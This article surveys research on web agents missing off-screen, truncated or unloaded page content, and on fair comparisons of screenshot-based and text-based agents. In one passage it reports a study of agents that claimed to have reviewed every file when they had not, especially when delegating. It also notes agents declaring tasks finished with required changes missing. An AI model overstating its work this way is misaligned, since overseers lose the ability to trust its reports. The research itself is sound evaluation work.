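A harness could send the agent the whole page instead of telling it how much is missing. A full-page screenshot of the returns page would show the sale exception without the agent having to scroll. Some agents already have this option. For example, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose screenshot tool captures full pages through Playwright.

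A full-page screenshot would solve the problem on the returns page, as long as the text stays large enough to read. But it would still leave some content out, and models sometimes fail to use text in a picture even when they can read it.

### What a full-page screenshot leaves out

*Browserbite* (2015), a paper about a tool that compares how pages look in different browsers, describes two ways to capture a full page. The first is to take screenshots while scrolling and stitch them together. A menu bar that stays fixed on the screen then appears in several screenshots, and removing the copies can introduce errors. The second is to enlarge the browser window to the height of the page and take a single screenshot.

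Neither method reveals everything that belongs to the page:

- A product list that scrolls in its own panel usually keeps its height, so the picture shows the same few products however tall the picture is. If the panel fills the window, the full-page screenshot is the same as an ordinary one.
- The browser doesn't draw the text in closed tabs and collapsed sections. On OpenAI's parcel-pickup page, the pickup code would still be missing.
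- Some content loads only when the visitor scrolls near it. The software behind *ScreenParse* (2026), a dataset of labelled screenshots, has a full-page mode that scrolls down to trigger this loading. The researchers nevertheless built the dataset from the top viewport of each page, to keep it consistent.
- An endless feed has no bottom, so the harness has to stop somewhere and the picture ends at an arbitrary point.

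These gaps are harder to notice than a page cut off at the bottom of a window, because a full-page screenshot often ends with a footer and looks complete. If 10% of the shop pages with a rule about sale items hide it in a collapsed section, then by the earlier calculation, an agent that finds no rule in a full-page screenshot should be only 87% sure that there is none.

### How small the text becomes

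Models accept images only up to a certain size. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the longer side can have up to 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 for the others. The API normally shrinks larger images to fit, but it rejects oversized screenshots from the computer and browser tools, so the harness has to shrink those first.

If the text on the returns page is 16 pixels tall, shrinking the 5,400-pixel page to the current limit makes it

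16 × 2,576 / 5,400 ≈ 7.6 pixels

tall. With the older limit of 1,568 pixels, it would be about 4.6 pixels. These are font sizes, and most lowercase letters are only about half as tall.

OpenAI allows much larger images for GPT-6 Astra. The API keeps the returns page at full size under the "original" and default settings, but the "high" setting shrinks it until the text is about 9 pixels tall.

The harness can also keep the text at full size by cutting the page into slices and sending them together. The table is for a page 1,440 pixels wide. The token counts follow from OpenAI's formula and Anthropic's resizing code.

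| How the model receives the returns page | Height of 16-pixel text | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later, one image | 7.6 pixels | 2,300 |
| Other Claude models, one image | 4.6 pixels | 840 |
| Claude 4.7 and later, three slices of 1,800 pixels | 16 pixels | 10,140 |
| GPT-6 Astra at "high", one image | about 9 pixels | up to 3,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra at "original", one image | 16 pixels | 9,126 |

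Keeping the text at full size therefore takes roughly 10,000 tokens with either company's models. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, the three slices cost about four cents and the shrunken page about one cent. Scrolling to the end one screen at a time would take about 36,000 tokens without caching. Slicing uses fewer tokens than that but is wasteful when the answer is on the first screen.

Shrinking a screenshot can make the model less accurate. In *PIXELRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about pieces of web pages. It answered 90.5% correctly at full size, 85.4% with half the pixels and 73.8% with a third. When the whole returns page is sent to recent Claude models as a single image, it keeps only 23% of its pixels. Larger models may lose less accuracy, and even this small one scored 91.0% with a third of the pixels after training on shrunken images.

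Very long pages, such as the full list of 340 chargers, exceed the limits. GPT-6 Astra's API would reject a single image of the list at the "original" setting. Claude would need it split into 20 slices, which would use about 96,000 tokens.

Slicing the screenshot can cut through a line of text or separate the rows of a table from their column headings. Overlapping the slices protects the text at the cuts but shows some products twice, so the model has to avoid counting them again. Anthropic recommends putting a short text label before each image. A label like "Part 2 of 3" would also work as a completeness signal.

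The model also has to receive all the slices. In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, the harness showed the agent one block of the full-page image at a time, and showed the next block only when the agent found no valid action or chose to scroll. An agent that treated the top of the returns page as enough would never receive the rest, even though the harness already had it.

### Adding the rest of the page as text

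Another option is to keep the ordinary screenshot and supply the full page as text. Yeh and Chang (2026), in *PagePilot for Web Automation Based on Multi-Agent Architecture*, added this to WebVoyager's way of working with screenshots. Their system, PagePilot, prepares each observation in four steps:

1. If the page loads content on scrolling, PagePilot scrolls down to load more. On YouTube, this brings in up to 50 comments, while none load by default.
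2. It cleans the page's HTML and converts it to Markdown, a simple text format.
3. A language model picks out what is relevant to the task and passes it on as an answer or a suggestion, such as a link to click.
4. The agent receives this text with a screenshot of the viewport and a note of the visible range, such as "0.00% - 42.29%".

A separate observer model checks the agent's progress after four actions and can send it back to the previous page. Yeh and Chang added these parts one at a time on some of their tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites:

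| Version | Tasks completed | Average actions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 30% | 5.28 |
| With the page as Markdown | 43% | 6.00 |
| With the relevant parts picked out | 43% | 4.46 |
| With more content loaded by scrolling | 52% | 4.16 |
| With the observer | 60% | 4.81 |

The first gain, of 13 percentage points, is hard to interpret because the Markdown adds the off-screen part of the page and also repeats the visible part as text. The agent may have done better because it had more of the page, or because it no longer had to read the words from an image.

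The 9-point gain from loading more content is better evidence that missing content was a problem, because the agent already had the page as text by then. But the full set had only 61 tasks, so 9 points is six tasks at most. A language model also judged which tasks had succeeded, and it may have counted some failures as successes. On PagePilot's Chinese tasks, automatic judging gave a completion rate of 69.5%, while human judges gave 60%.

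The extra text added little to the cost. In a separate comparison on Mind2Web tasks, PagePilot completed 53% for about $20, and WebVoyager completed 23% for about $18. These figures exclude the free open model that processed PagePilot's text. Both agents used GPT-4o, which is now old.

The text sometimes misled the agent. When asked to find a research centre's web page, it followed the text suggestion and never clicked the link. Yeh and Chang tell the agent to rely mainly on the screenshot, because an agent that relies too much on the text tends to overlook requirements such as sorting by price.

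### Text that models can read but fail to use

Two studies from November 2026 compared how models answered from text and from pictures of the same text. Both used documents rather than web pages.

In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) gave models 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long articles. Qwen3.8-27B answered 92.7% correctly when given the articles as text and 88.2% when given them as images, even though the text in the images was 19 pixels tall, larger than on the returns page. When Ge asked the model to transcribe the images, it recovered 98.7% of the words.

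The few missing words could still have caused the errors if they came from important sentences. To check this, Ge searched the transcripts for the sentences that the model had quoted in its reasoning when it worked from the text. A sentence counted as recovered if at least 95% of its words appeared in the transcript.

The transcripts contained 93.3% of these sentences for questions the model got wrong only when using the image, and 94.8% for questions it got right both ways, a difference small enough to be chance. So the model could usually read the evidence for the questions it got wrong.

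This check could count a 20-word sentence as recovered even if its "not" were missing. Ge's other test avoids this problem by giving a model its own transcripts as text. Kimi-K3 answered 94.7% of the questions correctly from its transcripts, 94.8% from the original text and 92.4% from the images, so its transcripts evidently contained nearly everything it needed. The model also wrote about twice as much when it worked from the images.

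In *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026), each image contained only the passages needed to answer one question, so the model did not have to search for evidence. With characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the correct answer into a transcript for 84% of the questions. It answered 70.8% of those questions correctly from the original text, 66.4% from its own transcript and 55.7% from the image. Shi calls the 10.7-point difference between transcript and image the "read–use gap".

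When the model answered wrongly from the image, it usually picked something else from the same passage. An agent could make the same kind of mistake on the returns page by applying the general 30-day limit to sale items, even though the exception is visible.

### Reciting the evidence first

Shi also tested whether transcribing the text in the image before answering would help the model. On 180 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9% when it answered directly and 58.9% when it wrote a transcript first in the same response. To rule out an effect of the extra length, Shi inserted different text at the start of the model's response. The model scored 57.8% after its own transcript, 51.7% after an equally long row of dots, and 45.6% after the transcript for another question.

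Ge tried something similar, telling Qwen3.8-27B to find and transcribe the relevant passage before answering. The model did no better on hard questions and scored 5 points lower on a comparison set. It quoted the right sentence more often, but still missed the neighbouring sentence or the qualifier that decided the answer.

The results probably differ because Shi's images contained only relevant passages, while Ge's model had to choose what to copy from a whole article. A web agent also has to choose what to copy. If it copies only the sentence that seems to answer the customer's question, it may include the general policy and leave out the exception. Transcribing the whole policy would be safer.

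The gap depends heavily on text size. On pages from real documents, Shi found no gap for Qwen3-VL-8B on text evidence at a resolution where characters were about 24 pixels tall. At about 6 pixels, the gap was 25.8 points, even though Shi counted only questions where the model could read the evidence. Text on the shrunken returns page is 7.6 pixels tall, close to the bottom of this range. So even when a model can transcribe the text in a full-page screenshot, it may not answer questions from it reliably.

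The newest models have less of this problem. On 90 questions, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points, which could be chance, and Gemini 4 had no gap. Open models that reason before answering also had small gaps. Their reasoning usually quoted the evidence, and when Shi made two of them answer without reasoning, the gap came back. The problem is still a concern for a harness that uses a small model without reasoning to save money.

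### How screenshots can do worse and better than text

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in many more models. It presents 1,500 questions in two forms, as text and as a picture of the same words. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% with text to 57.8% with pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%. In preliminary tests with two open models, larger fonts helped, but even at the best size the models scored lower than with text.

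Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their system, PixelRAG, searches Wikipedia for material relevant to a question and passes the three best results to a model. It stores the articles as 30 million screenshot pieces, each 875 pixels wide and up to 1,024 pixels tall. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, PixelRAG scored 78.8%, compared with 71.6% for the best system that searched extracted text.

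The two results are compatible because VISTA-Bench keeps the words the same and changes only their form, while PixelRAG also changes which material the model receives. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by combining each kind of search with different inputs. They used a version of PixelRAG without its specially trained search model:

| What the system searched | What the model received | SimpleQA | News questions |
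|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The screenshots | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Screenshots | Text read from the screenshots | 72.2% | 64.5% |
| Extracted text | The text | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| Extracted text | Pictures of the text | 67.4% | 56.6% |

The bottom two rows repeat the VISTA-Bench comparison, and turning the same text into pictures again lowered the scores. In the top two rows, screenshots scored higher than text because a real screenshot keeps tables, layout and photographs, some of which are lost when software converts the page to text. The news questions also came with a photograph, which gave screenshots a further advantage on them.

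Searching screenshots also helped by finding better material, even when the model received only text, though this made little difference on SimpleQA. In over half the cases where text search failed, the extracted text contained the answer but ranked too low to reach the model.

The result also depends on the model. Most of the older models that Wang and colleagues tested did better with text, while nearly all the recent ones did better with screenshots.

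Whether text or a screenshot works better for a web agent depends on the page. A returns policy written in plain paragraphs loses little when converted to text, and weaker models are more likely to use it correctly in that form. A table comparing the terms for different products may be easier to follow as an image.

### Telling unseen content from unused content

An agent that wrongly says there is no sale exception may not have received that text, or may have failed to use it. To find out which, a developer has to check the images as the model received them, after any shrinking, not the original page. This is easier if the harness records where each image came from. *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshot tool returns the scroll position with its analysis of each viewport. The agent doesn't treat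 that analysis as a description of the whole page.

The developer can then narrow down the cause:

1. Look for the exception in everything the model had when it answered. If it isn't there, the content was unseen. This includes screenshots that the harness had already dropped, as WebVoyager does after three observations.
2. If an image contains the exception, ask the same model in a separate request to transcribe that image. If the transcript lacks the exception, the text was probably too small or unclear to read.
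3. If the transcript has the exception, replace the image with the transcript and ask the original question again. If the model now answers correctly, it could read the exception but failed to use it in the picture. If it is still wrong, the cause is more likely its reasoning or the wording of the question.

The transcription request shouldn't mention sale items, since that would tell the model what to look for.

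The developer should also repeat the original question with the image several times, because a model's answers vary. Ge warns that even among questions a model got wrong three times out of three, about a third ended up in that group by chance. If the model sometimes answers correctly from the image, one correct answer from the transcript proves very little.

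## Do text pipelines make the same mistake?

Text pipelines also produce false absences and false totals, because text can be as incomplete as a screenshot. For example, the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses a research agent to search a historical archive. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the agent's search tool fetched at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that told a user there were only 20 would be wrong, even though it had read the output correctly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) used this system to test whether a clearer notice prevents such errors.

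Models often use text more reliably than a picture of the same words, but only if the text reaches them.

### Where text gets lost

The simplest cause is a length limit, like the 50,000-character cap in Anthropic's browser tool. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined 11,189 tool results from an agent that diagnoses faults in Linux systems. The harness had truncated 3,827 of them, about a third, although the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's input limit. It kept only the start of each long result, so whether the model received a piece of information depended on its position. In the truncated results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

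Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks. One of them, smolagents, removes the middle of any observation longer than 20,000 characters. On a long returns page, this could delete the sale exception but keep the footer. Without a notice at the gap, the text would look complete.

To study such cuts, developers have to log how long each result was before the harness shortened it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares a 100,000-byte limit with a 30,000-byte one. The logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any result had reached the 30,000-byte limit.

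A second model can also leave out text when it summarises the page, as in PagePilot. If the summary covers the general returns policy but omits the exception, the harness hasn't reached any limit, so it has no truncation to report.

Retrieving only the parts of a text that seem relevant carries a similar risk. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) simulated the keyword searches that coding agents use to find files. In 221 of 500 programming tasks, the search missed the file that needed changing. In one of these, the file's path shared no words with the problem description. A search for "returns" could likewise miss a paragraph headed "Final sale".

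Finally, the agent may have access to the text and never open it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (*Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, 2026) saved long reports from a chemistry simulator as files and gave agents a table of contents. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, usually relying on a file they had created. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it unopened in about 10%. When the prompt named the report as the source to trust, the GPT models opened it almost every time. These agents had a second file with the same result, so they had less reason to open the report than a shopping agent has to read a returns policy.

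### Pages that are empty until scripts run

Many pages contain little text until the browser has run their scripts. Yutori's *The bitter lesson for web agents* gives the example of a basketball score on nba.com. The initial HTML has only a placeholder for the score. A few hundred milliseconds later, a script fetches the result, 125 to 109. A text pipeline that downloads the HTML without running scripts will not receive the score, however long it waits.

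The usual fix is to open the page in a browser and extract the text after the scripts have run. Yutori describes a shop page where this wasn't enough. The size menu showed on screen that a 25.4 mm osmium cube was sold out, but the menu's HTML listed the cube like any other option. The stock level was in a block of data that a text extractor would normally discard, and ChatGPT got the answer wrong.

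Yutori sells a web agent that works from screenshots, and these are two hand-picked pages. A vision agent can also fail on the first page if the harness takes the screenshot before the score loads. But a person would recognise a grey loading box as unfinished, and a vision model might too. The HTML has a similar clue, because the placeholder's name contains "Skeleton", a common term for a loading placeholder. A pipeline that extracts only the prose would remove the markup, including that clue.

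The full HTML structure is also very long. In Yutori's sample of 250 pages, the median was about 82,600 tokens, roughly eight times as many as the full-size image of the returns page. Full HTML uses the most tokens of any way to supply a page as text, and an accessibility tree is usually much shorter. Still, the length gives developers a strong reason to filter or cut the text, which can remove parts an agent needs.

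### The Agent Reading Test

The Agent Reading Test, released in April 2026, helps developers find out how much of a page reaches their agent. Its ten pages cover problems such as length limits, tabs, content that needs scripts, and broken formatting. The agent gets an ordinary task on each page, such as listing the settings an API accepts.

The pages also contain marker strings, such as "CANARY-TRUNC-10K-fox", that have nothing to do with the task. On the long page, these appear at increasing depths, with labels including 10K, 40K and 75K. The developer then compares the markers that the agent reports with an answer key. Markers account for 16 of the 20 points, and the quality of the agent's answers accounts for the other four.

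The pattern of missing markers is more useful than the total, because two agents could both score 12 for different reasons. If an agent reports the 10K marker but none of the deeper ones, its text probably ended between 10K and 40K. If it reports every marker on the long page but misses those inside tabs, the length limit didn't cause the misses.

But a missing marker doesn't prove that the agent missed anything useful. After kaycebasques shared *Agent Reading Test* on a forum, one commenter guessed that 90% of the agents people use would fail it unfairly. The commenter argued that many agents use a cheaper model to summarise each page for the main one, and that this model would leave out meaningless strings. The test's author replied that this loss was one of the main points of the test.

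Both have a point. The main model doesn't receive the whole page, but a good summary of the returns page would drop a nonsense string and keep the sale exception. A fact that changes the answer would be a fairer marker for such systems, though a model could still receive the fact and fail to mention it. One user's reported score is anecdotal, because it depends on that user's model, harness and settings.

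### Silent and announced cuts compared

Jeffries came closest to a controlled test of silent versus announced truncation. He kept each tool result the same and changed only the wording describing it. One version left out a limit or other important detail, as the archive's tools had done. The other disclosed it, so the output for 1920 began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents".

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions about 32 tool results, five times with each wording. The table shows how many answers contained a claim that was false or that the evidence couldn't support.

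| What the original wording left out | Unsupported claims, original wording | Unsupported claims, full wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of a document | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| More results matched than the tool listed | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| A page number was only an estimate | 120 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 |

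The top row covers false absences, where the tool had searched only the first million characters of a document and found no match for a word that appeared later. The original wording included the false statement "Searched the FULL text", and removing it accounts for part of the improvement. The second row, on false totals, is closer to silent truncation, although "Found 20 document(s)" also sounds like a total. Jeffries allowed agents to say that the search had found 20 documents, and counted an error only if they presented 20 as the total for the archive.

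The full wording also contained instructions, which for the partly searched documents told the agent not to tell the user that the word was absent. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the facts and how much from the instructions. The tool results also came from known problems, so the error rates don't show how often such mistakes happen in normal use.

In the last row, the full wording only changed a label such as "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]". Users had asked for the number of a scanned page, which wasn't in the output. With the full wording, the agent told users this in only 7 of 120 answers. In others, it gave the document number or an identifier from the archive link instead. A short label may not be enough if the agent has to work out what it implies.

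A second model that checks the answer doesn't solve the problem if it receives the same incomplete text. Jeffries gave three checking models false answers about absences and totals. The models accepted the false answers in all 60 checks with the original wording and rejected them in all 60 with the full wording.

He also gave checkers 46 false answers that agents had written. When he gave the checkers the missing facts but asked only whether each answer was "supported", they still accepted 61%. They rejected all 46 only when he gave them the facts and asked whether each answer was correct. A checker for the returns page would likewise need more than the agent's screenshot.

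Developers can look for such wording in their own tools. Jeffries had coding agents check whether each tool's output to the model matched what the tool had done. They found that one tool in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, searched only recent messages but reported older ones as not found. The project has since accepted a fix.

### When agents can look again

The agents in the wording experiment had no tools, so they couldn't search again or request the rest of a result. Sehgal and colleagues tested an agent that could. With complete results, it identified the cause of a fault in 14 of 15 runs. With cut results, it succeeded in all 15, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68. The fault was caused by a very busy process that appeared in several places, so the agent could find it another way.

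A second fault, which left fewer traces, was harder to find. In a replay of data from a real system, the cut removed every record in the list that contained the cause. The agent found the cause in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and in none of the 5 runs with cut results. These are very few runs, and the three failures with complete results happened for other reasons. But the sale exception resembles this second fault, because it appears in only one place on the page.

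Looking again may also fail if the agent doesn't know what went wrong. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live data services that sometimes processed a query incorrectly without returning an error. One service returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". In 41% of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent told the user that no matching records existed. In 28% of the 94, it said so without qualification. Agents tried a different term in 11 runs but never found the records.

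This failure differs from truncation, and the researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose platform they used. But their study measures false absences more directly than most, because they recorded what the agents told the user. The problem also had a simple fix. For one setting, all 88 attempts used a term that the service didn't recognise. After the researchers put the accepted terms in the tool's formal definition, none of 89 attempts did.

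### What agents do after a notice

Coding agents often narrow their query when they are told that text is missing. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 recorded runs with 56,164 observations, of which 518 contained a truncation marker. In 468 of these, the harness also advised the agent how to recover, for example by searching for specific lines. The agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of the cases with advice, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases with only a marker. Only one agent ended its run after receiving advice.

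The gap is too large to be easily explained by chance, but we can't conclude that the advice caused it, because the advice wasn't assigned at random. The runs used two harnesses, two models and many different commands, and any of these differences could have affected both the notice and the response.

An agent that has searched too many files can easily narrow its search, but one that has printed a long test log may have no obvious narrower request to make. If the advice appeared mostly after searches, agents that saw it would narrow their requests more often even if they ignored it. Adding the advice to a random half of the notices would show whether it has an effect.

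An agent that narrowed its query also may not have recovered the missing text, and Kumar didn't measure whether it did. The collection leaves out runs that reached their step limit, so it may omit some of the agents that coped worst.

Agents seem much less likely to request the next part of a result. Petrova and colleagues studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. When a response was too long, agents could request the next part, but none in the logs did. The researchers haven't confirmed this with other software. The finding is compatible with Kumar's result, because a new, narrower search doesn't count as requesting the next part.

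On the returns page, an agent that behaves this way could search for "sale" and find the exception, but never read on to check for other exceptions.

The notice probably also works better in the result than in the tool's documentation. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes search tools with a documented limit of five results. When a search returns five calendar events, the model still assumes there are no others. The paper gives this as an example of a failure, not as a comparison of the two placements.

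*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that check whether another agent completed a task. In its prompt for office software, the notice "[TRUNCATED_WARNING]" means that the end of the accessibility tree is missing. The agent must not make assumptions about the missing part, and should interact with the software or look at an earlier step to get it. The harness repeats this rule with each observation.

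This is a good model for a web agent because it explains what the notice means and what to do next. But it also tells the agent to check for the warning before assuming the tree is complete, and, as with Anthropic's browser tool, a tree without a warning may still be incomplete.

Even agents with a record of what they have read may overstate how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to review sets of files. When they hadn't opened every file, they claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of their reviews and admitted that they hadn't in only 19.6%. The agents' own actions determined which files they read, so the harness wasn't simply hiding text from them. Misleading reports were more common when agents delegated some of the work.

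### What carries over to screenshots

The wording experiment is the best evidence so far for telling a vision agent how much of a page it hasn't seen. Neither a text agent nor a vision agent can tell from the content it receives that something is missing. If telling a text agent that 4,752 documents are unlisted stops it from reporting a false total, telling a vision agent that 4,500 pixels of the page are below the viewport might do the same.

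But the second line is less informative, because 4,500 pixels could contain 30 more chargers, a sale exception or a large footer. A count such as "showing 1–20 of 340" would be closer to the notice that worked in the experiment.

Text and screenshots also give a model different evidence that content is missing when there is no notice. Every cut in the Linux study left broken JSON, a structured text format, so the model had some evidence of a problem, whereas a screenshot can end neatly between two paragraphs. But a model can learn that screenshots usually show only part of a page, and extracted text gives no such general reason for doubt. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

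Kumar's figures are the least likely to carry over to vision agents. A coding agent can narrow a search with one command, and long outputs and search tools are routine in its work. A vision agent may have to scroll several times, find the right panel and recognize when the page didn't move. Hu and colleagues found that agents often clicked something visible when they should have swiped, so a notice that reliably changes what an agent says about a page might still not make it scroll.

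## How can vision and text agents be compared fairly?

Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compares two agents running on Claude Sonnet that did the same job in an admin panel. The job was to find a customer's latest pending order, accept all of that customer's pending reviews and mark the order as delivered. The agent working from screenshots used about 551,000 input tokens, while the agent that got the same records through an API, a direct interface for software, used about 12,000. Reflex, whose web framework can generate such APIs, writes that "The interface is the only variable."

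But changing the interface also changed what each agent received and could do, and the test differed in other ways too:

| | Vision agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content received | The part of the page in the screenshot | All the records that matched its request |
| Completeness signal | Page controls, if they were in the picture | Text such as "page 1 of 4 with 50 results per page" |
| Prompt | A 14-step walkthrough | The task in six sentences |
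| Tools | Clicks and other browser actions | Requests that list or update records |
| Software connecting it to Claude | LangChain, through Browser Use | Anthropic's own library |
| Runs | 3 | 5 |

Reflex's *500,000 Tokens to Click a Dropdown* describes the same test and both prompts. At first, the vision agent also got the six-sentence prompt. It accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on, because the other three were further down the page. Reflex then wrote the walkthrough, and the 45-fold figure comes from the runs that used it. In those runs, the vision agent used between 407,000 and 751,000 tokens, or 33 to 62 times the API agent's average.

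The failed attempt is more informative than the ratio. Reflex blames the failure on the lack of a signal that the page continued. But the API agent received both the missing reviews and the page count, so we can't tell from the test which of the two the vision agent needed. Giving the vision agent only the page count would have been a simple way to find out.

### Other sources of a misleading gap

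Leaderboards often mix differences between models with differences in their input. In *WebForge* (2026), a browser benchmark, two models that can't process images, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, completed 48.8% and 50.2% of the tasks. Models that can process images completed 51% to 59% when also given only text, so the two models' middling rank partly reflects the lack of images rather than weaker reasoning.

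"Text" also covers very different inputs. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 330 workplace tasks, giving them either the accessibility tree or the page's HTML. Switching from the tree to HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 73.3% but lowered that of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, from 46.4% to 27.6%. If a GPT-5.1 vision agent scored 65% on these tasks, a developer could truthfully report that it did better or worse than the text agent, depending on which text input they chose for the comparison.

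Text layout affects scores. Three models scored between 8.5 and 12.8 percentage points lower when Enomoto and colleagues marked the HTML's structure with indentation instead of tags. Memory also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with limited reasoning, rose from 28.5% to 39.4% when it also received its last four observations. If the text agent gets a longer history than the vision agent, the difference in their scores will therefore partly reflect the difference in history.

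The choice of websites can favour one type of agent. In *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of business software, agents did worst with screenshots alone and best with both screenshots and the accessibility tree. But older business applications often have incomplete trees, so the text agent may also miss content.

In *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) kept the harness, models, tasks and 50-step limit the same and varied whether the agent received the accessibility tree, a viewport screenshot or both. The tree mattered most, and screenshots could not replace it. On searches for specific products, adding a screenshot to the tree even reduced GPT-5.4's completion rate from 69% to 52%.

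Still, replacing screenshots with a tree can change what information the agent receives, since a tree may include products below the viewport. The answers in WebMall were also sets of product-page URLs, which don't appear in a picture of the page, so an agent with only screenshots needs the harness to supply them some other way.

### Choosing a product or isolating a cause

Whether these differences are a problem depends on the purpose of the test. A shop choosing an agent for its customers wants to know which complete system works better. Each system should have the prompt, tools and screen size that its developer recommends, since the shop would use it that way. The test has to hold constant what the shop cares about, such as the tasks, the definition of success and the limits on time and money. The result applies to whole systems and doesn't show why one did better.

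To test whether screenshots cause false absences, a researcher needs to change one thing at a time. This may mean running a product in a configuration no one would sell, such as without access to page text or with another product's screen size.

*Harness or Model?*, a September 2026 study of coding agents, shows that a product comparison may provide little evidence about causes, or even about products in general. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and in an independent one. The overall solve rate was 1.25 percentage points lower in Anthropic's harness, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 7.5 points higher.

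That small average difference hid two much larger ones. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower on tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points higher on programming-contest problems. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. An average could easily hide differences between web agents too. If nine out of ten questions have their answer at the top of the page, a vision agent and a text agent may have similar averages even if the vision agent fails whenever the answer is further down.

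### Two harnesses on the same altered websites

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, also from September 2026, comes closer to isolating causes. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven imitation websites, including a shop, an email service and a travel site. Each agent attempts every task twice, once on the normal site and once after a single set of changes, called an "intervention". The instruction, starting point and definition of success stay the same.

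The interventions alter the site's content, its stored data, its network traffic or the page in the browser. For example, when the task is to find the cheapest item in a category, the altered version adds three similar products at the same lowest price. The site also ignores the first two attempts to add an item to the cart but reports that they worked. Every intervention must leave a trace that the agent can find and a way to recover. The benchmark then checks the site's database to decide whether the agent succeeded, regardless of what the agent claims.

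Three models ran in both a text harness and a screenshot harness. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| Model | Text, normal site | Text, altered site | Screenshots, normal site | Screenshots, altered site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Comparing results on the normal and altered sites within one harness gives a clean estimate of the interventions' effect. On 140 of the tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell only from 76.4% to 66.4%, so the altered tasks remained quite feasible.

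Comparisons between the harnesses are harder to interpret. The interventions lowered the screenshot agents' success rates by fewer percentage points than the text agents', but by a larger share of the original rate. Gemini, for example, lost 38% of its successes with text and 53% with screenshots. The ranking of the models also changed, as Opus was the weakest of the three with text but the strongest with screenshots.

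On the normal sites, the screenshot agents scored 21 to 51 points lower than the same models using text. The text harness is described as removing off-screen and covered elements from its accessibility tree, so the text agents also had to scroll. Off-screen content therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

The harnesses differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap. The screenshot harness doesn't show the model its last action, any error message or the page's address. It also requires the model to give the coordinates of each click, whereas a text agent names an element from a list. In most of the screenshot runs that Gemini and Opus failed on the altered sites, the agent repeated the same action at least five times. An agent that clicks just beside a button and gets no error message could easily keep repeating the click.

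The provider-specific screenshot sizes work for comparing products, but they also affect what each model can read. For example, a sentence 800 pixels down a page is visible to GPT-5.4, whose viewport is 900 pixels high, but off-screen for Claude, whose viewport is 768 pixels high.

The agents also failed in different ways with text and with screenshots. On altered sites, 75% of the classified failures with text were runs that the agent declared finished although a required change was missing. With screenshots, 42% were of this kind, and 57% were failures to act effectively. But when agents using screenshots declared a run finished, they were wrong more often than the same models using text: 66% against 54% for Gemini, 94% against 65% for GPT-5.4, and 65% against 55% for Opus.

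### A design that separates content, medium and signal

BreakingWeb's method of changing one thing and keeping the task fixed also suits partly visible pages. To measure false absences, though, the task should be a question about the page, so that poor clicking doesn't obscure the result. The experiment needs three factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Observation | Viewport screenshot; text cut to the same viewport; images of the full page; full text |
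| Completeness statement | None; accurate |
| Place of the answer | Visible at the start; off-screen; absent from the page |

Crossing them gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. All use the same model and prompt, such as the neutral prompt described earlier.

The cut text is the most important of the four observations because it separates content from medium, which ordinary comparisons mix. It has the same content as the viewport screenshot but the same medium as the full text. The harness can build it by getting each line's position from the browser and keeping only the lines inside the viewport. Filtering by element, as BreakingWeb does, is less exact because a long paragraph that is only half in view may be kept whole.

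The pictures and the text should also give the same hints about whether the page continues, so the researcher should hide the scrollbar and end the viewport between two paragraphs. The full-page images need large, clean type. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) is further evidence that models often answer worse from pictures of text than from the text itself, but Liu and colleagues found that large, clean type can nearly close the gap.

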